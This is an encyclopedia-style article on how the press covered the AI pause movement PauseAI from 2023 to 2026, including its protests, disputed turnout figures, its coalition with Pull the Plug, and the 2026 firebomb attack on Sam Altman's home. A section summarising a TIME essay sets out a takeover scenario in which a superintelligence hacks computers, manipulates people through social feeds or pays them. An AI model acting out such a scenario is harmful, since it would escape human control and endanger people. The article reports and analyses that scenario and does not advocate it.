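# Media coverage and public reception of PauseAI

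## What PauseAI is and how the press first described it, 2023 to 2025

PauseAI is an international protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to pause the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, until developers can show that these systems are safe. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. The pause would rest on an agreement between governments, since a company or country that stopped alone would expect its rivals to overtake it. PauseAI UK, the British branch, organises the London protests under its director, Joseph Miller. Holly Elmore founded and leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation.

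PauseAI's name echoes a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The letter called for an "immediate pause" to large AI experiments (Hurst, 2023, *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*). According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the letter, which asked for a six-month pause. On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the signatories of a one-sentence statement that put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

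Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. A "doomer" is someone who thinks this is likely, and the word is usually disparaging. Framing is the choice of what a news story presents as its subject, its cause and its main characters. Two reporters can agree on the facts of a protest outside an AI company and still frame it differently, one as a warning about human extinction and the other as a row over a military contract.

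### A frightened founder and a handful of protesters, 2023

PauseAI began with very small demonstrations. The group lists protests at Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco from 19 May 2023, and one at a Microsoft office in Brussels on 23 May. In a press release for the Brussels protest, PauseAI (2023) said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of superhuman AI ending humanity, and asked who would board an aeroplane if half its engineers gave it the same odds of crashing. The group asked governments to hold an international summit and impose a pause. It targeted Microsoft because the company had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

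Politico's story, headlined "The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels", was about the size of the crowd, and the article's web address gives the number of protesters as five. PauseAI lists the story in its own media coverage under a grander title, "Anti-AI protesters descend on Brussels". Members later came to dislike the term "anti-AI". When the newsletter Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, a reader from the movement wrote in to insist that PauseAI was "not anti-AI, we are anti-AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do any intellectual task a human can.

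PauseAI's first London demonstration, in King's Cross, had two participants. Two years later, in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, Foot told readers of the Islington Tribune, a local weekly, that the paper had been the only outlet to report it.

In June, the European broadcaster Euronews ran *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, Khatsenkova's (2023) profile of PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma. She reported that the group had nearly 300 members and that he had taken leave from running a technology company to work on it. He told her there was "a real chance" that someone would invent a superintelligent machine within a couple of months, which did not happen. He feared an AI that could find "zero-day" vulnerabilities, security holes that hackers discover before anyone has fixed them. If companies and governments had by then connected AI systems to power grids or weapons, he thought a hostile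 system could shut them down.

Khatsenkova also included his reasons for wanting a summit rather than a promise from the companies. He argued that companies and nations compete, so nobody could simply ask them to stop, and one government had to call the others together. She then turned to the sceptics, including Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, who had mocked the May statement as technology leaders overpromising their product. The full headline, "Could AI lead us to extinction? This activist group believes so", attributed the belief to the activists.

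Wired's profile by Morgan Meaker, *Meet the AI Protest Group Campaigning Against Human Extinction*, appeared the same month. Meaker introduced Meindertsma in tears as he described warning his niece about AI, after which she had a panic attack. Readers therefore learned how the fear of extinction had affected a family before they encountered it as a claim about AI. Meaker also consulted experts.

Wired told readers in its standfirst, the summary line beneath the headline, that the group's warnings "aren't that far-fetched". It seems to have assumed that readers would find the warnings strange, but it gave the warnings some credit.

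Other interviewers paid little attention to the tears. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced Meindertsma as a database engineer who had co-founded Argu, an online platform for involving people in democratic decisions, and who ran the software firm Ontola. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence* opened with the observation that members of Congress would talk about fake news, job losses, scams and deepfakes, but hardly ever about existential risk, the danger to humanity's survival.

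### The movement in its own words

Meindertsma made his own case in TIME on 20 July 2023, in *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction*. He wrote the essay with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform public debate about existential risks. It focuses on the AI laboratories and the argument for a pause. It doesn't describe any protesters, and it mentions PauseAI only in the note on its authors.

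The argument starts from AI that performs a broad range of mental tasks as well as people do. AI research is one of those tasks, so such a system could improve AI, and the improved system could improve it further. Barten and Meindertsma called the result an "intelligence explosion", ending in a superintelligence that outsmarts people the way people outsmart insects. It would pursue whatever goal it had, which might come from a malicious or careless person or have been corrupted in training. To achieve that goal, it could hack computers across the internet, manipulate people through their social media feeds, or pay them.

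Barten and Meindertsma expected human extinction to come about as a side effect of an AI system pushing an unrelated goal to its limit, even if the system hated no one. Humans have driven other species extinct in the same way, by growing food and expanding their economies.

The laboratories' answer was alignment, the attempt to make an AI act according to human values. The essay objected that people do not agree on values. What Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would want from a superintelligence may differ from what a textile worker in Bangladesh would want. It also objected that nobody knew how to make even the existing systems reliably do what anyone wanted. Engineers usually solve such problems by trial and error, but the two men argued that in this case the first failure could leave no chance to try again.

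PauseAI's proposal was more specific than most news reports of it. Governments would ban the training of any model likely to be more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Regulators would judge a model's likely capability by the amount of computation used to train it, and would adjust the limit as programmers learned to achieve the same results with less computation. Only large companies and data centres could train such models, which made enforcement realistic. The United States and the United Kingdom could act quickly because the leading laboratories were there. A treaty would follow, perhaps at the AI summit Britain was planning for the autumn, and some control over computer hardware would come later. Development could resume only once regulators were convinced that a given model would not risk an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or a takeover.

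At least one sympathetic reader thought the weak spot was a comparison with chess. Barten and Meindertsma had written that nobody can predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian grandmaster, but anybody can predict that he will win. The reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about extinction risk write, that the cleverer side does not always win if it starts from a worse position. He said he could beat the strongest chess program if it played without its queen. Carlsen also has a record of victories, while there is no record of wars between humans and AI. Another participant answered that an AI would start with its own advantages in knowledge and, above all, speed. That answers the objection about the starting position, but not the one about the lack of a record.

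Activity grew that autumn. In *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, organisers announced protests in seven locations in six countries for 21 October, and on 1 November PauseAI demonstrated outside the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Go Mobilize*, a study that compared AI protests with the campaigns against genetically modified crops, found that small AI protests had received "outsized media coverage". It also found few policymakers who regarded AI as an existential threat, and it was unclear whether any of them supported a pause.

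### The Pentagon takes over the headlines, February 2024

In January 2024 OpenAI deleted the ban on military uses of its models from its usage policy, and within days news outlets reported that it had taken on the Pentagon as a client. On the evening of 12 February protesters gathered at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters as employees were leaving work. The fullest account is VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*, which reported dozens of people from two groups, PauseAI and No AGI. The protesters pleaded with OpenAI's engineers to quit.

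PauseAI's list of coverage includes six headlines about that evening. Four are about military work or the Pentagon, such as "AI protest at OpenAI HQ in San Francisco focuses on military work" and "Stop working with Pentagon: OpenAI staff face protests". None mentions extinction. The other two make the crowd sound large, although it was only a few dozen people. In Futurism's headline the protesters "swarm" the building, and in NewsBytes's they "surround" it. Nine months earlier, Politico had joked about a protest of five people.

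The event's organizers were partly responsible for the military emphasis. In their description of the event, they promised to "demand that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon" and argued that a company that revised its ethical limits when convenient could not be trusted. Elmore told VentureBeat that Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but in November it turned out that the board could not. She saw the changed usage policy as another broken assurance and a reason for regulation from outside. But her main demand was "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe", which readers could hardly have guessed from the headlines.

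The German technology site The Decoder framed the same facts differently. Its article, *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*, drew on VentureBeat's reporting, put AGI in the headline, and stated that the protesters' main concern was AGI, not the military. It added that OpenAI's reported work for the Pentagon was on cybersecurity, which makes the contract sound less like a weapons programme.

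Yet neither article mentioned extinction in its headline or text. They described the danger of AGI as a shift in power and a loss of jobs and meaning. This partly reflected the views of one speaker, Sam Kirchner, the head of No AGI, who feared a world in which machines did everything and people lost the purpose that work gives them. His group opposed AGI under any conditions, while PauseAI would accept it if someone could build it safely.

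### Thirteen countries, twenty people, May 2024

PauseAI held its next large protests on 13 May 2024, about a week before governments met in Seoul for a second AI summit. Time covered them that day in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024). The article led with the movement's spread, with protests in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. In London, Gordon found "20 or so" people outside the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, chanting "stop the race, it's not safe".

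PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries, more than double the six of the previous October, so it had clearly learned to organise abroad. But only about 20 people protested in London, a centre of AI research and of worry about AI, so the number of countries is a poor guide to the number of protesters. Gordon's description of the movement as "small but growing" seems about right.

She asked people for their reasons. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, had lost work since the release of ChatGPT, but said her main motive was fear of what later systems might do. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, criticized the companies for taking other people's work without permission and for how they treated their workers. Anthony Bailey, who carried a sign comparing the human race to Russian roulette, expected the pursuit of profit to produce the systems that would be hardest to control.

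Gordon then examined whether experts shared the fear of extinction, a question the February headlines had not prompted. She reported a split among the three men often called the godfathers of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had said publicly that the technology might lead to human extinction. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought that people were "exploiting the fear about the technology". In her article, the protesters appear as people who had taken one side of a real scientific dispute, some of whom also had a grievance of their own.

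Wired covered PauseAI again for the same protests, but Matt Reynolds's article, *Protesters Are Fighting to Stop AI, but They're Split on How to Do It*, focused on the activists' dispute over tactics. In it, Meindertsma called the declaration that governments had signed at Bletchley Park a small first step and asked for binding treaties, citing the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as one model. But focusing on the split shifts attention from whether the activists are right to whether they can stay united.

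Kirchner and another former participant, Guido Reichstadter, founded Stop AI that year because they favoured civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore later said in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

OpenAI presented its new model GPT-4o on 13 May, the same day as the San Francisco protest. The public broadcaster KQED covered both events in one headline, "As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause in Risky 'Frontier' Tech". The headline from the local television station ABC7 was only about the new model.

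### A broken promise at Google DeepMind, summer 2025

On 30 June 2025 PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters, this time accusing Google of breaking its promises on safety testing, a complaint that did not depend on anyone's view of superintelligence. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, agreeing to test new models rigorously and to disclose whether outsiders, including governments, took part. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a testing report, and the report it published about a month later did not mention external testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to external testers but did not name them, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* (2025), and when reporters asked whether governments had been involved, the company would not say.

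PauseAI's demands were equally narrow. *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to state for every release which agencies and outside bodies had tested the model and when. It conceded that current AI was not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. A moratorium remained PauseAI's "ultimate goal", but the protest was about precedent. PauseAI argued that a company that ignored its commitments while the stakes were low would be unlikely to keep them later.

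Some observers mistook the narrower complaint for the whole programme. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the name PauseAI "might be misleading" because the group was not specifically in favour of a moratorium. PauseAI's own page for the protest shows that this was wrong, but the mistake is easy to make about a campaign that asks for a timetable of reports.

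The Islington Tribune covered the protest twice, with a different framing each time. In his preview of 27 June, Foot listed the risks as including fake news, polarisation, the collapse of democracy, military uses, environmental damage and the chance that humans might lose control of key decisions. He did not name extinction, though he closed with a joke about the public laughing at AI pictures through "the impending apocalypse". A week later, Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* opened with the warning that everybody could be wiped out. She then described the mock trial that protesters staged on DeepMind's doorstep and quoted Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia and said that AI would "kill you and your kids". She covered the broken promise after that, and job losses towards the end. Google DeepMind gave the paper the same reply both times, saying it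 was committed to developing AI "safely and securely". It did not address the missing report.

PauseAI had predicted that more than 100 people would attend, but the *Overview* put the turnout at about 60. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gave a slightly lower figure, "just a few dozen people", to show how much the movement had grown by the much larger London march of February 2026. Even 60 was a record for PauseAI UK, whose largest protest until about then had drawn fewer than 50, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. That June the branch had held a training conference in London for around 60 volunteers from various countries. If many of them stayed on for the protest, as Bergman's flight suggests some did, the turnout is weaker evidence of support among Londoners than it looks.

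At the end of August 2025, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments. Fortune's report, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), focused on the politicians and described PauseAI as the "political activist group" that had published their letter. A couple of months later, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release, which it had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI UK lists this change among the results of its first year, but its only evidence that the letter played a part is that the change came afterwards.

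## The London march of February 2026 in differing accounts

On Saturday 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK marched through King's Cross with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against harms AI already causes. Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, had founded it at the end of 2025. Pull the Plug wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make decisions, and to carry out those decisions. Three smaller groups joined the march: Mad Youth Organise, which wants a tax on technology companies to fund mental health programmes; Blaksox; and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. The marchers met at noon outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road and stopped for speeches at Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. They finished in a Bloomsbury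 church with a hot meal and a discussion.

PauseAI's one demand, stated on its event page, was that the head of every AI company "publicly state their support for a pause in principle". Executives who agreed would be promising to support a pause if every other company and country paused at the same time, with independent auditors checking compliance with a treaty. PauseAI counted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as having already agreed, because he had told the journalist Emily Chang that he would support such a pause, which left the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic still to agree.

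PauseAI and Pull the Plug gave people different reasons to sign up for the march. PauseAI began its case for the demand with scientists' warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Pull the Plug's sign-up form for the same march, *March Against The Machines*, doesn't mention extinction or a pause. On the form, the group describes lives "stripped of creativity, security, connection, and a livable future" because of a few technology companies, and asks for citizens' assemblies.

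The groups did not quite settle on a name either. One version of PauseAI's event page, with 24 sign-ups, is titled "March Against the Machines". Another, with 92 sign-ups, is titled "AI Safety March", so PauseAI probably switched to the milder title as the numbers grew. Pull the Plug kept the combative title, although the group insists in its *About Us* that it is not "anti-AI", a label that PauseAI's members also dislike.

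### How many people came

Estimates of the turnout range from 100 to "thousands". Lloyd Evans (2026) gave the lowest in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a piece for the conservative weekly The Spectator. MIT Technology Review put the crowd at a couple of hundred, as did Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, a report on a campaigning news site. PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 in its press release that day.

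The highest attendance figure is in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), an account by one of the group's media volunteers of her day. But a text headed "XR UK", the group's usual abbreviation, gives "nearly 300". Salleh posted that text to a mailing list in late March (*for concern of biocultural regionalists*, 2026).

| Source | Figure | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| Evans, The Spectator | 100 | Activists at the opening rally on Pentonville Road |
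| MIT Technology Review | A couple of hundred | People at the march |
| Text posted by Salleh | Nearly 300 | People outside OpenAI's office |
| Transformer | 300 | People present at the peak |
| PauseAI | More than 300 | People who marched |
| Pull the Plug, in Transformer | 500 | Everyone who came during the day, including to the assembly |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | "Thousands" | People who marched |

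The estimates of 300 and 500 differ largely because the two groups counted differently. Miller explained in the comments on *One year of PauseAI UK* that people come and go during a protest, and PauseAI's figures tend to reflect the largest number present at any one time. Pull the Plug counted everyone who took part over the whole day. Its total still requires many people to have come and gone, because the assembly after the march was small. Real Media reported "dozens" of people there, and one participant described a dozen or so tables, with six people at his own. Most of them had presumably marched first, so the assembly alone can't account for the 200 extra people.

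Miller called the figure of 300 "highly uncertain" because the crowd had grown too large for anyone to see all at once. "A couple of hundred" and 300 could easily be estimates of the same crowd. An attendee who wrote about the day on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss extinction risk, also guessed 300, and gave an 80% chance that the true number was between 200 and 500.

Evans gave a number only for the start, before any latecomers had arrived. But OpenAI's office is on Pentonville Road, so his rally of 100 must be the same gathering that the Extinction Rebellion text puts at nearly 300. The two figures can be reconciled only if he counted early, or if the text gives the size of the march as the size of the rally.

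Apart from the volunteer who reported "thousands", no witness, friendly or hostile, put the crowd at more than a few hundred people. Even Pull the Plug, which had every reason to pick a high number, gave a figure no higher than 500. The volunteer was walking near the front with the stewards and may have had a poor view of the crowd behind her.

The figures also changed meaning as other sites repeated them. Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) reported that "up to 500" people marched through King's Cross, using Pull the Plug's total for the day as the size of the march.

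### The claim to be the largest ever

Before the march, PauseAI wrote on its event page that it expected the protest to be the largest ever "focused exclusively on the risks of AI". In its press release afterwards, it called the march the largest protest "focused specifically on AI". Transformer made a narrower claim, calling it the biggest AI protest in the United Kingdom.

Three weeks later, the campaign *Stop the AI Race* organised a march in San Francisco. It also wanted company heads to commit to a conditional pause. According to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, about 150 people took part, and most seemed to think AI was quite likely to kill everyone. The essay claims the US record only for "AI safety" protests, and its author supposed that people with other motives had held larger ones against AI or data centres.

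London's 300 is twice San Francisco's 150, but the record depends on counting everyone who marched. Some came about copyright or data centres, and they hardly belong in the total for an AI safety protest. If the march is instead treated as a protest about AI in general, it has to be measured against other AI protests, whose sizes nobody seems to have compared. Miller wrote that PauseAI and Pull the Plug were present in equal numbers, which would give PauseAI about 150, though he thought this was a slight underestimate because many people had come for both groups. The record is therefore plausible for AI safety, but by a smaller margin than the headline figure suggests.

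Miller also told the press that "every protest we hold is bigger than the last", but later acknowledged that the February 2025 protest had been smaller than the one before. He said he had been too busy to put much work into it, and that attendance always depended strongly on the work put into organising. The increase from about 60 people in June 2025 to 300 therefore reflects more organising and a new partner as well as any growth in public concern.

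### The quarrel over the coalition

The attendee who posted on LessWrong believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, but otherwise rather likes AI. This was his first protest, and he came away with mixed feelings. He estimated that about half the placards were PauseAI's and a third were Pull the Plug's. The speeches affected the mood more, and most struck him as generic left-wing hostility to big technology firms. One speaker objected that nuclear reactors would power new data centres, and the attendee couldn't see why that was bad. He liked the speech by Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, and didn't think PauseAI had behaved badly.

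He planned to judge the march by its coverage. He might feel better about having gone if journalists treated it as being about extinction, but he would regret adding to the turnout if they wrote about the wickedness of billionaires.

Another marcher, sayyesdono, made the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*. The blogger heard too much "doomer anti AGI rhetoric", and thought it helped to hype the technology while ignoring how most people encounter it. Each marcher seems to have noticed mainly the speeches they disagreed with.

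A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the LessWrong attendee's account was about right, but that the march was for the general public and journalists, and the politicians who hear from them, rather than for LessWrong readers. They added that more people had come and that diluting the message had done little harm. The volunteer argued that someone who worries about people losing power to machines is already on the way to worrying about extinction.

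PauseAI UK has a similar strategy. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller described fears about jobs and autonomous weapons as "a good stepping stone" to the fear of extinction. He saw the danger in this, since a campaign can always win short-term support by watering down its message, but he considered the name PauseAI a safeguard because it contains the main demand.

One conversation on the march is a small test of the stepping-stone idea. A lawyer in his thirties saw the crowd passing and asked the Extinction Rebellion volunteer what she feared most about AI. She thought first of warfare and surveillance, but found them hard to explain to a stranger, so she told him about the energy and water that data centres use. He admitted that he was worried about his job, because AI sometimes wrote better than he did. They parted agreeing that society should discuss these questions now. By her account,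 extinction never came up, although he was the sort of person the march was supposed to reach.

The two sides also used the same words for different things. The volunteer used "a loss of control" to mean systems appearing in workplaces and schools before anyone had asked for them. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, used the phrase in PauseAI's press release to warn about superintelligence. The volunteer's pause would last until people had decided together what to build, while PauseAI's would last until developers knew how to build it safely. That could take much longer, and a public vote in favour of AI would not end PauseAI's pause.

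Organisers can attract a mixed crowd while making a single demand. The writer Robin Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, joined another San Francisco march that July because it asked for one thing, a conditional pause almost identical to PauseAI's. He would have stayed away from a march about "AI BAD". *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal for people to join the same march, warned them to expect marchers who cared about water use or who refused to use AI at all. It argued that if people who fear extinction stay at home to avoid the noise, "the noise is all that's left". Unlike the San Francisco march, the London march had organisers who were themselves asking for different things.

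### The coverage by the attendee's test

Reporters generally did not present the march as being about extinction. The attendee found SW Londoner, a local news site, surprisingly positive in its coverage and MIT Technology Review mixed. MIT Technology Review mentioned human extinction as the most extreme in a long list of worries that also included online slop, the low-quality material that people mass-produce with AI. PauseAI UK also counted The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered the march.

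Transformer focused on the range of people in the coalition. Its reporter quoted Fournes telling the crowd "We do not agree on everything", and found that the environment was one of the subjects marchers raised most. One of three picture-book authors and illustrators had spent six hours making a flag with the words "AI is the thief of everything". Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, was afraid of being turned into a paperclip, a reference to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up everything else, including people. The reporter treated his fear with respect, as one motive among several, and asked whether people with such different motives could stay together.

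That partly meets the attendee's test. It also suggests the coalition had reached people who don't read AI news, which PauseAI could not easily do alone. The reporter had expected everyone to be talking about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but the marchers asked about it had not been following it.

Accounts differ on the speech by Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices. Real Media summarized fully and approvingly her argument that digital platforms profit from spreading health misinformation and that regulators should audit their algorithms. Transformer's reporter observed that she hardly mentioned AI. Evans did not name her, but he evidently meant Kent when he described a lecturer in digital economy whose talk on attention spans was so dull that people began chatting.

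Real Media's account fails the attendee's test completely. It opens with the Pentagon's plans for military AI, then moves to corporate power and the electricity that data centres need. It says Fournes quit the AI industry after twelve years on "realising the dangers", but does not specify those dangers. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), which summarises the coalition's statement for readers who follow regulation, mentions the pause and the citizens' assemblies but not extinction. Miller's safeguard worked up to a point, since the demand in PauseAI's name was reported without the reason for it.

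PauseAI was partly to blame. Its invitation had put extinction first, but its press release mentioned extinction only in a quotation from Russell, who said most experts put the chance at 10 to 50 percent if companies build a superintelligence. The release also opened by demanding that company heads support a pause, and left out the condition that everyone else would pause too. A journalist using it would have had little reason to lead with extinction, and could easily have read the demand as a call for each company to stop.

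Evans's account was the most hostile, yet it made the fear of extinction the hardest to miss. The Spectator Australia published it seven weeks after the march under the heading "No life", so readers would have taken it as a humorous column. Evans reported that a student of about 19 started a chant of "If they build Big AI, every one of us will die", and that the marchers took it up enthusiastically. He mocked them for blocking an ambulance and repeating slogans like robots, and ended by saying that "most of them can't wait to die".

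Evans told readers what the marchers feared but not why, and his only real argument was about work. He recalled that experts in the 1970s said the silicon chip would leave almost everyone in Britain idle by 1999, and that new technology instead created more jobs than it destroyed. That may reassure a lawyer worried about his job, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill people.

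PauseAI's coalition with Pull the Plug does not fully explain what reporters left out. The PauseAI volunteer pointed out that the Anthropic dispute and the war with Iran were competing for coverage that weekend. A protest at OpenAI in February 2024, two years before the joint march, also produced headlines about the Pentagon and none about extinction. The two groups held separate marches in autumn 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed only harms that AI was already causing.

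## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the "doomer" label, April 2026

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, six weeks after the London march, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and told security guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

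According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the suspect was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI executives and their investors and listed names and addresses. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) quoted another phrase from the document, "our impending extinction", in their Associated Press report *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*.

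Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and he also faces federal explosives and firearms charges. The judge who refused him bail accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but thought him a danger to the public, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might have helped him. On 8 July his lawyer said he had been in acute psychosis during the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

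### Thirty-four messages

PauseAI became part of the story because the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages there, or roughly one every three weeks. PauseAI says none explicitly called for violence, though moderators flagged one as ambiguous and gave him a warning. He had no role in the group, joined no campaigns, attended no events and received no support.

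PauseAI condemned the attack and banned him. A moderator began deleting his messages, which is routine after a ban, but stopped once the group realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI disclosed the deletions itself, which was wise, since they would have looked much worse if a reporter had revealed them.

The count of 34 is PauseAI's own, and the group did not publish the message it had flagged as ambiguous. Fortune quoted a 3 December 2025 post from the server: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Readers can't tell whether this was the flagged message. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reported that the suspect had used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", apparently after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and that his tone had hardened over time.

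Outlets gave this link very different weight. The Associated Press mentioned PauseAI near the end of its report, after the charges and the police evidence. Feiner's article for The Verge, *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world*, quoted PauseAI's denial at some length. She discussed the attack alongside a shooting in Indianapolis, where someone fired 13 shots at the door of a councilman who had supported a data centre and left a note reading "No Data Centers". She attributed the violence to widespread anger about AI, in which extinction was only one grievance.

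The headline of The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) presented the suspect's guilt as settled and described him as "likely driven by AI extinction fears". The site added PauseAI's denial in an update on 12 April.

Some reports also used the plural "attacks", because police had arrested two people after a gunshot near Altman's home on 12 April. It was unclear whether the shot had anything to do with him, and police later released both people.

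### Why Stop AI came into it

Fortune's article of 15 April was about two "anti-AI groups facing questions", PauseAI and Stop AI, whose names are easy to confuse. It made sense to cover them together because Stop AI's founders had come from PauseAI, the suspect had visited both groups' forums, and Stop AI had already been involved in a security scare at OpenAI.

Morgan (2026) reported in the online magazine UnHerd that Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had met through PauseAI. PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law, so they could not blockade an office in its name. Stop AI's members did block entrances and chain doors shut. Stop AI also wants a permanent ban on AGI rather than a pause.

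By autumn 2025, Stop AI was divided over how much to talk about death. It had marched behind a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All", but its new leader, Matthew Hall, thought that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Kirchner apparently disliked the softer message and stormed out of a planning meeting in November. He came back to ask for access to the group's money, and when the others refused, he hit Hall several times. Hall said Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

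Stop AI expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place. In a public statement, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat but had warned the AI companies because he might be a danger to himself or others. No attack followed, and he was still missing in April 2026.

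After the attack on Altman's home, Stop AI stressed that it had removed both founders in 2025. It also said the suspect had joined its public forum months earlier, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" According to the group, he stopped posting after someone answered with a firm yes.

Holly Elmore, speaking for PauseAI US, told Fortune that her group was being "really smeared". She had been flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the questions began. She pointed out that the suspect had posted on PauseAI's global server, not in the channels that PauseAI US uses to organise. Elmore had to answer questions about a forum that her group did not run, although Fortune explained that the two organisations were separate.

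The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, responded on the day of the attack. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible".

### Whether talk of extinction can lead to violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argued against the movement in Fortune's article. She said that when prominent people keep insisting that extinction is imminent, "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" can become radicalised without anyone telling them to hurt somebody. She named Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She didn't accuse PauseAI of calling for violence.

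Her evidence about PauseAI was mainly a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI" and stresses to activists how little time is left. The suspect's phrase "close to midnight" resembles the film's title but doesn't show that he had seen the film, because the Doomsday Clock made midnight a common image of catastrophe decades ago. Wright (2026) reported in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that Weiss-Blatt also read some of the suspect's Discord posts and concluded that he had undergone "a long radicalization process".

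Some of the best support for her view comes from people in Stop AI, who did not want to discredit the cause. After Kirchner vanished, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, publicly begged activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its organisers, told Morgan that Kirchner had become frantic about AI killing his sister, and she feared such anxiety had led to his disappearance. But Kirchner was a founder who had given much of his life to the cause, whereas the suspect in the Altman case posted only occasionally.

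Elmore answered that PauseAI had always prohibited violence, that it vets volunteers and controls its messaging to keep extreme views out, and that it seeks "democratic change through democratic means". This is decent evidence that PauseAI did not encourage the attack, but it doesn't really answer Weiss-Blatt's argument, which is about people who hear the message and never volunteer, because nobody vets the readers of an open server.

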